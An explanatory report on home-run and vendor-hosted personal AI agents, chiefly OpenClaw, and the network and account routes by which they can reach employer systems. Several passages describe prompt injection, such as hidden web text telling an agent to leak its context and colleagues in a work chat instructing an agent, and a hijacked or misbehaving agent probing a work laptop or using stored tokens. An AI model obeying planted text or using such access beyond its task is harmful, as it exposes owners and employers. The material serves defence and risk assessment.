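# Personal AI agents at home and the employer systems they can reach

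## What is a personal AI agent, and what does it hold?

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person by using that person's accounts, files and tools, often without waiting for a prompt. People use these agents to sort email, keep the family calendar, negotiate bills and write code. Some agents run on the provider's computers, and others run on a machine the owner leaves on day and night at home. Both kinds matter to employers because some of the accounts people connect are work accounts, and a home with an agent often has a work laptop too.

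A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so a bad answer has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. An agent can act without waiting for a person. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, picks an action. A tool, which is an ordinary program for something like sending an email or reading a file, carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next action, and this repeats until the job is finished.

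*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies persistence as a further difference. A conventional chat system is mostly stateless, while an agent of this type keeps running and stores its sessions, so a document it read on Monday can still affect what it does on Friday.

### OpenClaw

Most of what researchers know about agents in people's homes comes from OpenClaw, a free, open-source framework for building and running agents. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's version history. The code appeared on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. By 19 December it was called CLAWDIS and described as a "Personal AI Assistant". In early January 2026 it became Clawdbot, the name under which many people first heard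 of it, then Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. According to OpenClaw's own history, the change from Clawdbot to Moltbot came about because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent an email raising a trademark concern. The team dropped Moltbot within three days because nobody liked saying it.

In February, Steinberger joined OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). By May, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Pirch and colleagues ranked it sixth among all projects on the site. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies that other developers have made) for 26 August. Starring a project takes one click, so the star counts measure attention, and it is much harder to determine how many copies are running.

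The figures also show the rush slowing over the summer, which fits Franzen's (2026) report in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that public interest had cooled a good deal since its peak in March. Development has not slowed, and OpenClaw credits 933 contributors with version 2.0, released on 30 August. Franzen reads this version as a move toward teams and companies. It added shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with one agent, and made installation easier by starting from what is already on the computer, including existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and API keys (the codes that let a program use a paid service). OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), a later release, added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

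### One request, step by step

An owner out at lunch might send the agent a Telegram message asking it to go through the day's work chat and put any deadlines in the calendar. Jin and colleagues describe a similar use, and Pirch and colleagues trace the path a request takes through OpenClaw and related agents.

The message arrives at the gateway, the always-on program in OpenClaw that receives messages, calls the AI model and runs tools. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*, an adapter for each chat service first converts the message to a common format, and voice notes are turned into text at this stage. The gateway checks that the sender is allowed to message the agent, then puts the message in a queue, because handling two requests at once could corrupt the session. A timer or a signal from another web service can also start this process,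 so an agent can read an inbox at 6 a.m. while the household is asleep.

Next the software assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive as input. This includes the request, the conversation so far, relevant memories, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It also includes plain text files, which *Agents Unleashed* lists: USER.md holds information about the owner, SOUL.md holds rules for the agent's behavior, and HEARTBEAT.md covers when and how to connect to applications. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files. The files guide the model but don't bind it. An owner can write "never forward company documents" in one of them, but Pirch and colleagues note that later text in the context can override that instruction.

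The model outputs a structured request for a tool, here the one that fetches messages from the work chat. It may be following a skill, which is an add-on, often written by strangers, that gives an agent new instructions or code. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill mostly describes how to reach a goal and that the model selects which tools to call at run time, so one skill can lead to different actions on different runs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills.

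The tool then runs on the owner's machine or on a node, which is another device that is paired with the gateway and on which the agent can run commands. The agent starts in its own folder, called the workspace, but according to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, it can open files elsewhere on the computer unless the owner has turned on sandboxing, which confines its tools to an isolated area.

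The day's chat messages now join the owner's instruction in the agent's context. They were written by colleagues, customers or anyone else who can post in those channels. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text that an agent reads and obeys as if its owner had written it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with hidden text that tells the agent to disclose what is in its context, so the owner's request for a summary leads to a leak. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this type, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into a single shared context.

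If nothing of the sort happens, the model requests the calendar tool, which adds the deadlines, and the gateway sends a short reply. OpenClaw saves the session to disk, and the agent can write lasting facts to its memory files. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software condenses it. Pirch and colleagues warn that an error or a planted instruction can survive in the condensed version and influence the agent from then on.

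The owner has seen only a one-line confirmation on a phone that two deadlines are in the calendar, but the work messages the agent read to find them are now in a transcript on a home computer.

### What builds up on the machine

To act for someone, a personal AI agent needs access to that person's accounts. It usually gets this access through tokens, which are digital keys that let software use an account without entering the password again. Many tokens come from an OAuth grant, the permission a user gives by clicking Allow when an app requests access to, for example, read a calendar. The app then holds tokens for the account. How long they last and what cancels them depend on the service.

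OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what the software writes to disk and advises users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's main folder may contain secrets or private data. Jin and colleagues add that an agent can operate a browser that is logged in to the owner's sites.

| What is there | Where it sits | What it opens or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and logins for AI models | A database for each agent | The owner's account with the model provider |
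| Logins for chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack | The main settings file, a credentials folder or the system's environment settings | Messages, and the ability to send them |
| OAuth tokens for connected services | A shared database | Whatever the owner allowed when clicking |
| Access tokens for the gateway | The main settings file | The agent itself |
| Transcripts of sessions | The agent's database or session files | Private messages, file contents, command output, pasted passwords |
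| Memory and instruction files | The workspace | What the agent has noted about the owner and the owner's work |
| Skills and plugins | The workspace and shared folders | Other people's instructions and code |
| Copies of files the agent has handled | Sandbox folders, where sandboxing is on | The contents of those files |
| Browser sessions | The browser the agent operates | Any site where that browser is logged in |

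The maintainers recommend encrypting the disk and setting file permissions so that only one user account on the computer can read the folder. OpenClaw also redacts secrets from logs and transcripts, and no setting turns that off, although the maintainers warn that a transcript can contain a pasted password. These measures help against a burglar or a nosy housemate. They do much less against a program running under the same user account while the machine is on, because the operating system gives that program the same access as the user. The agent's own commands normally run under that account, so anyone who can steer the agent may be able to make it reveal its own keys.

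Storing an agent's files at home does not keep all its data there. Unless the owner runs a model locally, everything the model reads goes to its provider, and chat platforms still store their messages on their own servers. When the agent summarizes a work channel, at least one more company usually receives the text, and the employer may have no contract with that company.

Some owners limit the damage by giving the agent its own accounts. *The Clawtributor* (2026) is a blog post by Kip, an OpenClaw agent that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, for its owner, Ben Welsh. Kip submits code to the OpenClaw project through a GitHub account named kip-claw, so reviewers can see where the code came from. Employers normally issue one account per employee, so an agent that an employee quietly connects to work chat acts under that employee's name.

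OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each gateway serves one operator, or one team whose members trust each other. For an agent that a company team shares, the maintainers recommend a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts and no personal logins, because combining personal and company accounts "collapses the separation". Their concern is the employee's private data, but an employer could make the same argument about a household agent that now has a login to the company calendar.

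### Home-run and vendor-hosted agents

A home-run agent is a personal agent whose software runs on hardware its owner controls, such as a small computer at home. A vendor-hosted agent runs on the provider's computers. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and xAI's Grok Bot are of this kind. (People also install OpenClaw on rented cloud servers, which puts them in between: the owner runs the software and somebody else owns the hardware.)

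The two kinds do similar work. According to Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026), Meta acknowledged in September that OpenClaw had strongly inspired Muse, though it says it built Muse from scratch. ClawBeat's *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (2026), which summarizes a Platformer newsletter article, describes Muse filling in forms and paying bills through connections to bank accounts and Google Workspace, which many companies use.

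Home-run and vendor-hosted agents differ in who controls the machine. The owner of a home-run agent can open every file in the table above, change any setting and shut the agent down. The owner is also the only person maintaining it, so a security fix released while the family is on vacation may wait until they return. With a vendor-hosted agent, the provider installs the fixes and holds the tokens, and the user sees what the provider chooses to display. Muse displays a fair amount. ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026), summarizing a review in Lenny's Newsletter, describes an activity feed that logs individual steps and tool calls.

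The employer sees very little of either a vendor-hosted or a home-run agent. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) observes that a vendor-hosted agent is not visible to the company's endpoint security tools, the programs that watch company computers for trouble, and that the audit logs show only the employee at work. Both points also apply to a home-run agent. Endpoint tools watch only the devices on which the company has installed them, and an employee's own computer at home is not usually among them. If anything, a home-run agent is harder to distinguish from the employee, because its requests use the same internet connection the employee uses when working from home.

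A vendor-hosted agent works from a data center and ordinarily isn't on the home network, whereas one run at home may be on the same Wi-Fi as the company's laptop.

### An example household

For example, an employee who works from home a few days a week might run OpenClaw around the clock on a small computer in a cupboard. The employee first sets it up for family errands, likes it, and then connects it to the work chat and calendar, because most of the errands come from there. Later, the employee creates a token for the company's source code repository so that the agent can look into a failing software build. The token remains saved on the computer's disk.

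A company laptop sits on the desk. It is a managed device, meaning that the employer configures and monitors it. The computer in the cupboard is unmanaged, but both use the same Wi-Fi. The laptop also connects to the office through the company's VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that joins a remote computer to a private network. Internal systems therefore respond as though the laptop were in the building.

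Nobody here has bad intentions, and the employee may not have thought of the agent as a work tool. For the employer it is shadow IT, which is technology that employees use for work without the employer's approval. With that approval, it would be BYOD ("bring your own device"), the use of personal devices for work. Many firms have a BYOD policy for phones, but it may well not cover a computer that reads the work chat by itself at night.

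An agent running on a small computer at home can reach the employer's systems through the home network, the VPN and the user's work accounts. The home network connects the small computer to the work laptop, so an agent that goes wrong, or an intruder who has taken it over, can probe the laptop. The VPN connects the laptop to the company's internal systems, and the agent can use it if it gains control of the laptop, obtains the VPN login, or runs on a machine that is itself connected. The accounts require neither the home network nor the VPN, because the chat service, the calendar and, in many companies, the code repository are reachable from anywhere on the internet, and the agent already has the credentials. A vendor-hosted agent with the same permissions could also reach these accounts.

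## How can an agent at home reach work over the network?

The agent in the example household runs on a small computer, and unless its owner has sandboxed it, its commands can reach whatever that computer can reach. The work laptop receives the same connection attempts over Wi-Fi whether an intruder is steering the agent or the agent has misread a request. Sharing that Wi-Fi gives the agent very little access to the employer's systems. The serious routes open when the employee signs in to the company VPN on the agent's computer or lets the agent run commands on the laptop.

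### The shared Wi-Fi

Devices on a home network reveal a lot about themselves. Many use mDNS, a protocol for finding each other's services by sending messages to everything on the network. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) describes a phone that joined the open network a smart light bulb creates during setup. The phone's mDNS messages revealed which services it was looking for, such as Spotify Connect and Google Cast, and its last setup message exposed enough for a neighbor within range to join the home network. A compromised computer in the cupboard can listen in the same way, and will probably detect the laptop and learn its name.

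Getting into the laptop is much harder. A program on the laptop has to accept a connection from outside, and a firewall that blocks incoming traffic stops the attempt first. In the US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) tell employers to assume that outside networks contain hostile threats, and they list a working firewall among the things an employer can check before it lets a laptop connect. The risk comes from connections the firewall has been set to allow, such as those to a folder the employee once shared with the family or to a remote-login feature that someone turned on and forgot.

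A hostile machine on the same network can sometimes also get between the laptop and the router. Most web traffic now uses HTTPS, which encrypts the contents between the browser and the website, so the hostile machine can see which sites the laptop contacts but little else. If it tries to impersonate one of those sites, the browser shows a certificate warning, and the attempt succeeds only if the employee clicks past it.

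Other devices in the house are easier to attack than the laptop. *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which smart-home devices relaxed their checks for anything on the local network. An employer has more reason to worry about a family storage drive that holds copies of work files than about a light bulb.

An OpenClaw gateway may also broadcast its presence over mDNS so that the owner's other devices can find it. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the plugin that does this starts automatically on Macs, but on other systems the owner has to turn it on. The standard broadcast contains the gateway's role, port number and connection type. If the owner chooses a fuller mode, the broadcast also contains a file path that reveals the username, and it shows whether the machine offers SSH, a common way to run commands on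 another computer.

Receiving the broadcast doesn't give another device access to the gateway. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on its own computer, and those programs need a token or password. When OpenClaw runs in a container, an isolated package in which many hobbyists run software, it listens by default on all the computer's network connections but still requires authentication. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats*, written when the software was new, lists disabled authentication and revealing broadcasts among the default settings. The current defaults are stricter, so that part of the warning now applies mainly to copies that nobody has updated or whose owners have loosened the settings.

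Where an owner has opened the gateway to the home network, the danger to the employer runs through the agent and doesn't involve the laptop at all. Anyone with the gateway's shared token has full control of the agent, including its connections to work accounts. An owner who opens the control page over plain HTTP sends that token in a form that another machine on the network may be able to read. (Gateways that owners open to the whole internet are a larger problem of the same kind.)

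### The company VPN on the laptop

When the laptop connects to the company VPN, the VPN software creates a virtual network connection and changes the laptop's routing table, the list that determines where each piece of traffic goes. A full tunnel sends all traffic to the company first, except the small amount that keeps the VPN running. A split tunnel sends only some traffic to the company, usually just what is meant for internal systems, and the rest goes straight to the internet. Split tunnels put less load on the company's equipment, but they prevent the employer from inspecting much of what the laptop sends.

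Neither kind gives the computer in the cupboard access to the company's network. The new routes are on the laptop and apply to traffic the laptop sends. The cupboard computer has its own routing table, so if it tries to contact an internal company address, the request goes to the home router, which has no path to the company's network. It could get through only if the laptop forwarded its traffic as a router does, and an ordinary laptop does not do this unless someone turns on forwarding.

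Souppaya and Scarfone warn that with split tunneling, a PC with two active connections, such as Ethernet and Wi-Fi, might end up "inadvertently becoming a bridge between a trusted and an untrusted network". Some employers supply a separate box that runs the tunnel from the home, and anything the family plugs in behind it may then be on the company's side of the tunnel. Souppaya and Scarfone advise these employers to authenticate both the box and the person using it.

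The laptop's safety depends a good deal on whether the VPN software lets it communicate with the home network while connected. Even with a full tunnel, the laptop can sometimes reach the home network, because computers normally follow the most specific matching route, and the route to the home network is narrower than the catch-all route into the tunnel. Cisco's VPN client denies local access by default, which also protected default installations from a set of attacks that a researcher published in 2023. Palo Alto Networks offers the same restriction as an option. According to its *CVE-2024-3661 Impact of TunnelVision Vulnerability*, the restriction prevents employees from using a home printer, network storage or streaming devices from the laptop, unless the employer configures exceptions.

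### TunnelVision

A hostile device on the home network can also pull the laptop's traffic out of the VPN tunnel. Leviathan Security's *TunnelVision (CVE-2024-3661)*, published in May 2024, describes the attack. Home routers run DHCP, the service that gives each device an address when it joins the network. DHCP can also hand out routes, through a feature that dates from 2002. If the laptop accepts DHCP settings from the hostile device instead of the router, that device can supply routes more specific than the VPN's. The laptop then sends the matching traffic outside the tunnel, while the VPN software still shows a connection.

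The researchers could do this from an ordinary place on the same network, without controlling the router, so a hijacked computer in the cupboard would also be in a position to do it. An agent is very unlikely to do it by mistake, because it takes attack software and normally administrator rights on the machine that runs it.

TunnelVision diverts traffic from the VPN, but it does not break the VPN's encryption or give the attacker a login to the company. HTTPS still hides the contents of the diverted traffic. The attacker's machine has no tunnel of its own, so it can't pass traffic for internal systems on to the company. It would have to impersonate the internal server, and with HTTPS the certificate check should expose that. An old intranet page that takes passwords over plain HTTP has no such protection, which is one reason Leviathan Security recommends encryption for internal systems too.

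Vendors disagree about how serious the flaw is. Palo Alto Networks scored it 2.1 out of 10 for its own products and knew of no malicious use against them. WatchGuard, another VPN vendor, scores it 7.6, lists every version of its Windows and macOS clients as affected, and has published a workaround but no fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw two days after publication (GCVE, 2024). That is weak evidence about what has happened since, particularly because the victim's VPN looks normal during an attack.

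Android ignores the DHCP feature, so Android phones were never vulnerable. On Linux, VPN software can keep its traffic in a separate network environment that DHCP can't alter, which Leviathan Security considers a complete fix. Cloud Software Group reports that its Citrix client for Windows was not affected and that an update fixes the Linux one. Palo Alto Networks tells customers with Windows and macOS laptops to turn on a setting, off by default, that forces all traffic through the tunnel. NIST's *CVE-2025-4227* (2025) records a flaw in that feature, so the client also needs to be version 6.2.8 or 6.3.3, or newer. Some VPN clients use firewall rules to block traffic outside the tunnel. This keeps the traffic private, but the attacker can still block selected connections and work out which sites the laptop is contacting. An employee who doesn't trust the home network can connect the laptop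 through a phone's hotspot, which takes it off the shared Wi-Fi.

### A VPN login on the agent's own computer

The protections described so far apply only to the laptop, so they don't help if the employee installs the company's VPN client on the agent's computer. An employee might do this so that the agent can, for example, investigate a failing software build on a server that answers only on the internal network. Once the employee has copied the VPN profile across and signed in, the agent's commands go through the VPN under the employee's name, from a computer unknown to the employer. Kaspersky notes that personal devices frequently store corporate VPN configurations, which an attacker can use to gain a foothold in the company.

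Whether the copied profile works depends on the employer. Souppaya and Scarfone describe VPN servers that check the device as well as the user before letting anyone in. The server can look for current security updates, a sign that the company owns the computer, or a digital certificate the company issued to that device. A computer that fails may get limited access or none. An employer can also give company-owned PCs the most access and let personal ones reach only a limited set of systems. Malware can get around many of these checks, but an employee with a hobby machine usually isn't trying to, and the guide recommends the checks partly to stop people from accidentally using the wrong device.

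It also helps to require people to sign in again, for example after eight hours or after 30 minutes without activity, as Souppaya and Scarfone suggest. The eight-hour limit suits an always-on agent better, because the agent might keep a connection busy all night and never trigger the inactivity limit. Some employers have replaced the VPN with access to individual applications, which reduces what someone can reach with a copied login.

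### Mesh VPNs

A mesh VPN links a person's devices directly to one another wherever they are, whereas an ordinary company VPN connects each computer to a central server. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend Tailscale, a popular mesh VPN, over opening the gateway to the home network. An owner who follows their advice and wants to reach the agent from a phone will therefore have a private Tailscale network, or tailnet.

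Suppose the employee adds the work laptop to this tailnet to fetch an occasional file. Tailscale's *What devices can connect to or know mine?* explains that devices can connect only where a rule allows it, but a new tailnet starts with a rule that lets every device connect to every other. The agent's computer can now try to connect to the laptop from anywhere, even when the laptop is in the office. A program on the laptop must accept the connection, though, and the laptop's firewall may still block it, depending on its rules for mesh traffic. The owner can write narrower rules, or use a setting that Tailscale's *Manage client preferences* calls "shields up", which blocks all incoming connections from the tailnet.

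An employee's private tailnet does not by itself expose an employer that also uses Tailscale, because devices in different tailnets can't see or reach each other unless someone shares them. However, Tailscale groups people by the domain of the account they sign in with, so an employee who sets up the agent's computer with a work address could add it to the company's tailnet instead of a private one.

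A tailnet can also include devices that don't run Tailscale. Tailscale's *Subnet routers* describes how one device can act as a gateway to the network behind it. If the work laptop did this for the company network, every device the tailnet's rules allow, including the agent's computer, could reach internal systems through it, and by default their traffic would appear to come from the laptop. Someone would have to deliberately advertise the company's address range from the laptop, approve it in the tailnet's settings and, on Linux, turn on forwarding. Hobbyists are more likely to have a subnet router for their home network. It lets the owner's other devices reach anything on that network from outside, including a work laptop without Tailscale.

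### Pairing the laptop with the agent

The most direct route is to make the laptop a node by installing OpenClaw's node software on it. The employee might do this because the laptop already has the tools that the failing build needs. The node connects outward to the gateway, so the firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't interfere. While the VPN is connected, the agent's commands on the laptop can reach internal systems through it. The node also lets the agent use the laptop's browser, by default with its normal profiles, which may be signed in to company sites. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security guide called running commands on a paired Mac "remote code execution on the Mac". That term usually describes one of the most serious kinds of security flaw, but here it describes an intended feature.

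OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes two separate approvals. The first admits the device. When the node software contacts the gateway, the gateway records a request, which expires after five minutes unless the owner approves it. The second covers the commands the node offers. The node sends a list of them, and none work until the owner approves the list. If the node later offers more commands, the owner has to approve those too, but the earlier ones keep working in the meantime.

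The gateway then applies its own list of permitted commands for each type of device. According to OpenClaw's *Node command policy*, a Windows computer may by default show notifications and report its status and location. It may also let the agent operate the screen if the owner has turned that on at the computer itself. The agent can run arbitrary commands once the owner approves a request that includes that ability. Recording the screen or taking a photo requires a further setting.

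Being on the same Wi-Fi never counts as approval by default. An owner can choose to admit devices from a trusted range of addresses automatically, but even then the commands need separate approval. Two shortcuts approve the device and its first set of commands together:

- The owner can create a setup link, which works once and expires after ten minutes.
- The gateway can connect back to the new device over SSH and compare its cryptographic key with the one in the request. This check is on by default.

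The SSH check succeeds on a work laptop only if the agent's computer can already log in to the laptop without a password prompt. An agent with that access could run commands on the laptop even without pairing.

These rules work well to keep a stranger's device away from the gateway. They protect the employer much less, because the employee approves the request. After that, the laptop's own settings decide whether each command needs confirmation, and by default none does. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this as intentional design for a single trusted owner and treats the gateway and its nodes as one domain of trust. This is reasonable for a hobbyist with two private computers, but when one of the computers belongs to an employer, anyone who misleads the agent at home can run commands on a company laptop.

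The approval system has also had bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) describes one, fixed in version 2026.4.8, that let users approve nodes without the right to do so. OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) describes another that let someone reuse the owner's approval of a command on one node to run it on a different node. An attacker needed some existing access to exploit the first, and the second adds little risk for an owner who already approves everything without prompts.

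An employee with permission to pair the laptop can limit the agent's access to it. The OpenClaw node program accepts a fixed list of commands, and the owner can switch off browser access or require confirmation for each command. Removing the node at the gateway ends its access.

### Which routes need the least to go wrong

Each route in the table assumes that the agent has made a serious mistake or that someone has taken it over. The routes are in order of how much else must go wrong, starting with the least.

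| Route | What the employee has done | What else must go wrong | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop as a node | Installed the node software and approved its commands | The employer has not blocked the software | Whatever the employee can do on the laptop, including through the VPN |
| VPN login on the agent's computer | Installed the VPN client and signed in | The VPN accepts an unmanaged computer | The internal systems that the employee's VPN account can reach |
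| Laptop as a gateway from a private mesh VPN | Advertised the company's network and approved the route | The employer has not blocked the software | The part of the company's network that the employee advertised |
| Laptop as a member of a private mesh VPN | Installed the mesh VPN and signed in | A program on the laptop accepts the connection and has a flaw or weak password | The laptop |
| Shared Wi-Fi | Nothing unusual | The firewall lets the connection through, and the program behind it has a flaw or weak password | The laptop |
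| TunnelVision | Nothing unusual | An intruder runs a network attack, the VPN client is vulnerable, and the traffic has no encryption of its own | Some of the laptop's traffic |

The order of these routes is a judgment based on how the software works, since none of these sources measures how often each route occurs. The order of the first three could differ at a particular company. For example, an employer that accepts only its own devices on the VPN largely blocks the second route.

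The risk from the last two routes is easy to overstate. Work laptops already share Wi-Fi with untrusted devices, and an employer that has prepared its laptops for hotels and coffee shops has also prepared them for a compromised computer on the home network. The agent doesn't weaken the laptop's firewall, but it does make a hijacked computer in the home more likely, because it adds a machine that is on all night, can run commands and reads text from strangers.

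Those defenses do little against the first three routes, because the employee has authorized the connection. The agent also doesn't have to be in the house. An OpenClaw gateway on a rented server can join a mesh VPN and accept a work laptop as a node, just as one at home can. If the agent already holds a token for a work account that can be reached over the internet, it needs none of these routes.

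## How can an agent at home reach work through accounts and saved passwords?

If the employee in the example household turns off the VPN and takes the work laptop to a café, the agent in the cupboard can still read the work calendar, because it needs only an internet connection and a valid login or token.

Employees can give a personal agent access to work systems through OAuth consent, passwords saved in a browser the agent operates, or keys they create, according to ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News article. Synced browsers and chat connectors can also give it access.

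### What happens after the employee clicks Allow

Google's developer documentation describes how an OAuth grant works, and the process is much the same at other companies:

1. Someone registers the app with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the app from then on.
2. The app opens Google's sign-in page in the user's browser and requests certain scopes. A scope is a set of data and actions, such as reading the calendar or sending email.
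3. The user signs in, with a second factor if the account has one, and sees a consent screen with the requested permissions.
4. If the user clicks Allow, the app receives an access token and usually a refresh token.
5. The app attaches the access token to every request. A token for the calendar does not open the contacts.
6. The access token expires, usually after about an hour, and the app exchanges the refresh token for a new one.

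Unless the user, an administrator or the service cancels the grant, it can last a very long time. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, but each use provides a new one. Google's lapse after six months without use, according to Notebookcheck. An agent that checks the calendar every morning will never reach either limit.

The owner of a home-run agent often registers the app personally, whereas the provider does this for a vendor-hosted agent. OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), a tool that connects agents to Google accounts, has the owner create a project in Google's developer console and download the app's credentials. According to Google's *Authorize unverified third-party apps*, Google restricts unverified apps that read Gmail only if they have more than 100 users worldwide, so the restriction doesn't apply to this app, which has a single user. While an app's status is "Testing",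 its refresh tokens normally expire after seven days, but the gogcli quickstart explains how to avoid that.

The gogcli instructions tell users to authorize only the services they need, and the tool offers narrow options, such as permission to send email but not read it. The standard scopes are broader, covering both reading and writing for the calendar and all the user's files in Drive. A walkthrough from the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) ends with calendar, contacts, documents, files, email and spreadsheets connected.

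The skill that teaches agents to use gogcli, in a copy on the directory SkillsMP, recommends restricting an agent by limiting its commands, "not by under-scoping durable user auth". This saves the owner from signing in again for each new task. However, the command limits exist only on the home computer. Google enforces the token's scopes but not these limits, so anyone who gets the token can use everything it covers.

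### What employers allow by default

An employer can decide which apps its staff may approve. If it has never changed the settings, the vendor's defaults apply, and Microsoft's are much stricter than Google's.

Since the summer of 2025, Microsoft's default settings have required an administrator's approval before third-party apps can access files and sites (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft extended the rule to email, calendars, and Teams chats and meetings that autumn, according to its *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025). It then scheduled the same change for contacts, people and tasks in June and early July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

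On Microsoft's default settings, an employee can still let an agent send email under the employee's name and read the employee's own files. Users can approve any permission that isn't on the list in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, and neither that list nor the 2026 additions includes Mail.Send or Files.Read. Microsoft also exempts popular mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird. An employee who reads work email in one of these on the agent's computer may leave a copy of the mailbox where the agent can open it.

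These rules don't affect employers that have set their own policy, which may be looser. They also don't cancel permissions that users granted earlier. Few OpenClaw agents can hold an old permission for email or calendars from a company on the default settings, because the project's first code appeared in the same month that Microsoft finished removing users' ability to approve that access. Old permissions for contacts and tasks are more likely, since users could approve those until the summer of 2026.

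By default, Google Workspace lets users sign in to any third-party app, and the app can request any data that an administrator hasn't restricted. Administrators can instead allow only apps that request a name, email address and profile picture, or block every app they haven't approved. Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025) added a way for staff to request a blocked app, without blocking anything that worked before. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes unconfigured apps as "blocked by default", but that seems to apply to employers that have already restricted access, since the settings page marks the option that allows any app as the default.

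When an administrator restricts a Google service such as Calendar, Google revokes the tokens of apps the administrator hasn't trusted, so even an agent that an employee connected months ago loses its access.

Administrators can see which apps have used company data, what scopes each app has, and how many users it has, typically a day or two after an employee clicks Allow. An app that an employee registered at home will appear with one user and whatever name the employee gave it.

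### Access without a consent screen

Consent settings apply only when an app requests consent, and an agent has several ways to get in without doing so.

**Keys the employee creates.** In the example household, the employee generates a token on the source code repository's website and pastes it into the agent's settings. If the repository is a separate service, no rule in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace applies. For people who need only email, Nous Research, which makes the Hermes Agent framework, recommends a Gmail app password, a code that lets a program sign in without the second factor. According to its instructions, this takes two minutes.

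**The browser.** OpenClaw normally gives the agent a separate browser that doesn't share the owner's logins, although the owner can sign in to sites there. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes two other modes that use the owner's real, signed-in Chrome. One requires somebody at the computer to accept a prompt. The other works through a browser extension and needs nobody there, and OpenClaw recommends it for owners who are away and need their existing logins. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* rates the mode with the prompt as riskier than the separate browser because the agent can act inside the owner's sessions.

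Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that an agent connected this way can read everything in the browser profile, including cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. It also suggests using auto-connect on company dashboards that require single sign-on, where one company login opens many services. No scopes limit the agent, so it can do whatever the employee can do on the site. An employee whose company doesn't let agents connect to Outlook can still open Outlook in Chrome and have the agent read it from the screen.

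**Synced passwords.** Browsers can copy saved passwords between all devices signed in to the same browser account. If an employee adds a personal account to Chrome on the work laptop and saves the password for the expenses site, Chrome at home will also have that password. Work passwords can also reach the home computer if the employee uses the work account in a browser there, or uses one password manager account on both computers. The agent may therefore be able to reach work systems without the employee ever having decided to allow it.

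Sync usually copies passwords but not logged-in sessions, so the agent still needs a second factor on sites that require one. It can sign in to other sites with the password alone. OpenClaw can also fetch its own keys from password managers such as 1Password and Bitwarden, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets management*. This is safer than leaving the keys in a settings file, provided the login OpenClaw uses doesn't open the owner's whole vault.

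**Chat connectors.** An agent connected to the work chat can read its messages, and people in the chat may be able to write to the agent. OpenClaw warns that any allowed sender can get the agent to run commands, use the browser and open files, within the limits the owner has set. If the whole workspace is allowed, a colleague, or someone using a colleague's stolen account, can give instructions to the agent on the employee's home computer.

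### How the keys are stored

Early versions of OpenClaw kept unencrypted API keys in a single file that every skill could read (Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*). Kaspersky also found unencrypted passwords and keys in the agent's memory and chat logs. This makes the agent's folder an obvious target for malware that steals tokens.

Storage has improved since then. OpenClaw's settings can now refer to a key stored elsewhere, and gogcli puts its tokens in the operating system's keyring, or in an encrypted file on machines where that doesn't work. But moving a key doesn't remove old copies, and OpenClaw warns that an agent can still read any that remain in files its ordinary tools can open. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, by contrast, keeps credentials in plain text and relies on file permissions to protect them, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its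 API keys* (2026).

Encrypting the tokens protects them if a backup of the file leaks, but an always-on agent has to decrypt them when nobody is there to type a password, so the key is normally kept on the same computer.

### Second factors and password changes

The employee uses the second factor once, while signing in. Signing in produces a token, which the service then accepts without repeating the check. An app with offline access can renew its token "even when the user isn't present" (Jacobsen, 2022, *Use OAuth 2.0 tokens on your website, app, and servers*). A logged-in browser session also normally continues without a new code for each page. Someone who copies a token or session cookie therefore usually gets past the second factor as well.

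Employers can add checks that apply later. Conditional access, which sets sign-in rules based on device, location or risk as well as the password, can sometimes cover apps too. Google's version can block an app's requests as well as a person's sign-in. For apps that use Google's cloud computing platform, an administrator can also require a fresh sign-in every 1 to 24 hours, which would stop an unattended agent.

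Changing the password cancels some tokens but not others. The table combines Microsoft's rules with Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* and Notebookcheck's account of the grants that Google does not revoke.

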